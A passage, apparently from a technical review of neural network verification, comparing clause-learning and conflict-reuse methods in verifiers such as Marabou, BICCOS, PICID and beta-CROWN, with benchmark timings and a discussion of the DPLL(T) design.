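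Marabou records all phases fixed at each refuted subproblem, without shortening the list. In later queries, CaDiCaL checks the current phases against the inherited clauses after each round of bound propagation. It can rule out the subproblem or identify phases that the clauses force.

Long clauses are useful here because CaDiCaL can combine those from a large refuted subtree to rule out the whole subtree at its root.

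The developers measured the effect of learning on two tasks where running time was the main concern. In the first, a binary search looks for the largest change to an image that leaves a digit classifier's answer the same. The second concerns a neural certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Marabou tries each query for a few seconds and halves the input box if it runs out of time.

| | Largest safe change | Splitting the input box |
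|---|---|---|
| Mean time without reuse (s) | 315.6 | 84.1 |
| Mean time with reuse (s) | 233.5 | 43.9 |
| Speed-up | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| Tasks solved without reuse | 160 of 1,000 | 489 of 491 |
| Tasks solved with reuse | 185 of 1,000 | 491 of 491 |
| Mean conflicts recorded | 107.4 | 7.9 |
| Mean prunings and forced phases | 8.2 | 1.7 |

In the binary search, a query can inherit conflicts only from queries at larger radii. If Marabou proves a radius safe, every later radius is larger, so the conflicts from that proof cannot be reused. The reusable conflicts come from queries that found a counterexample or ran out of time.

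The speed-up was almost twofold, even though there were fewer than two prunings or forced phases per task. Each may have removed a large subtree. But the developers also gave Marabou a way to add and remove constraints without re-encoding the network. If only the incremental version used it, some of the speed-up is unrelated to conflicts.

A third task was to find a small set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could reuse. On those 70, reuse reduced the mean set size only slightly, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, but it often reached a given size sooner.

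In the box-splitting task, each half inherits conflicts only from the box that contains it, unlike in the usual picture of clause learning, so two unconnected computers could each process one half. The larger of the two speed-ups therefore comes from passing information down the tree of boxes, which plain branch-and-bound allows.

### The price of a short clause

Finding out which choices a clause can omit takes work, and each verifier pays for this differently:

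| Verifier | How it shortens a clause | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | elastic filtering | further LPs for each conflict |
| DeepCDCL | elastic filtering or a binary search | further LPs, on a separate thread |
| BICCOS | drops low-scoring splits and bounds the subproblem again | 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries |
| PICID | traces the limits used in the proof | a stored proof for every derived limit |
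| Marabou with conflict reuse | does not shorten it | none |

To limit overhead, BICCOS shortens clauses only during the first 40 rounds of the search. Although the published algorithm can shorten a clause repeatedly, in the experiments it made only one attempt per refuted subproblem, dropping up to half of the splits. Growing several trees takes another 2 to 10 seconds, which isn't worthwhile for a query that ordinary branching would settle in less time.

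These overheads help explain why the leading verifiers did so well without learning. β-CROWN processed about 1,760 subproblems per second in the GCP-CROWN experiments, so it could process roughly 5,000 to 35,000 in 3 to 20 seconds. The hardware and networks were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but a clause clearly has to save many subproblems to make up for the time spent on it. An LP-based verifier like Planet processes far fewer subproblems per second on a network of that size, so each one it avoids saves more time.

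Learning also saves little work when the search tree is small, because little work is repeated. β-CROWN visited about 900 subproblems per query on tinyimagenet, counting only queries that needed branching. Such a tree has about 450 leaves, and many of their conflicts will be too long to apply anywhere else. Bound propagation finds many implied phases by itself, as in NeuralSAT's example. On networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, verifiers often split the input box instead, which produces no phase conflicts to learn from.

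The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2024, now includes BICCOS, a form of clause learning. Adding it to what was already the fastest verifier brought gains of a few percentage points. PICID's speed-ups were much larger because it started from a slower verifier, where each avoided subproblem saves more time.

### Logic and arithmetic in one verifier

Isac and colleagues believe that most verifiers organise the search badly, either mixing Boolean and arithmetic reasoning completely or separating them so strictly that very little information passes between them. They recommend the DPLL(T) design instead. PICID connects its two solvers through a standard interface, so developers could replace CaDiCaL with another SAT solver that supports that interface.

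The modular design lets a verifier benefit from decades of work on SAT solvers and produce proofs whose logical part existing checkers can read. The evidence that it also makes verifiers faster is weaker. NeuralSAT and PICID both follow the DPLL(T) design, yet their results on ACAS Xu differed much more than those of PICID and the older Marabou search.

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, the BICCOS paper, makes two objections to learning in SMT-style verifiers. The first is that their conflict analysis treats each ReLU as a true-or-false variable and so cannot use the arithmetic to shorten a clause. PICID largely answers this objection because it derives its clauses from the arithmetic proof. The second is that a clause in a SAT solver has no effect until nearly all of its ReLU phases are fixed, whereas a cut can improve the bound before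 the verifier has split on any of those ReLUs. This objection still applies to PICID, which passes its clauses to CaDiCaL but does not add them to the LP. A verifier could do both, and the BICCOS paper lists translating SMT-style conflicts into cuts as future work.
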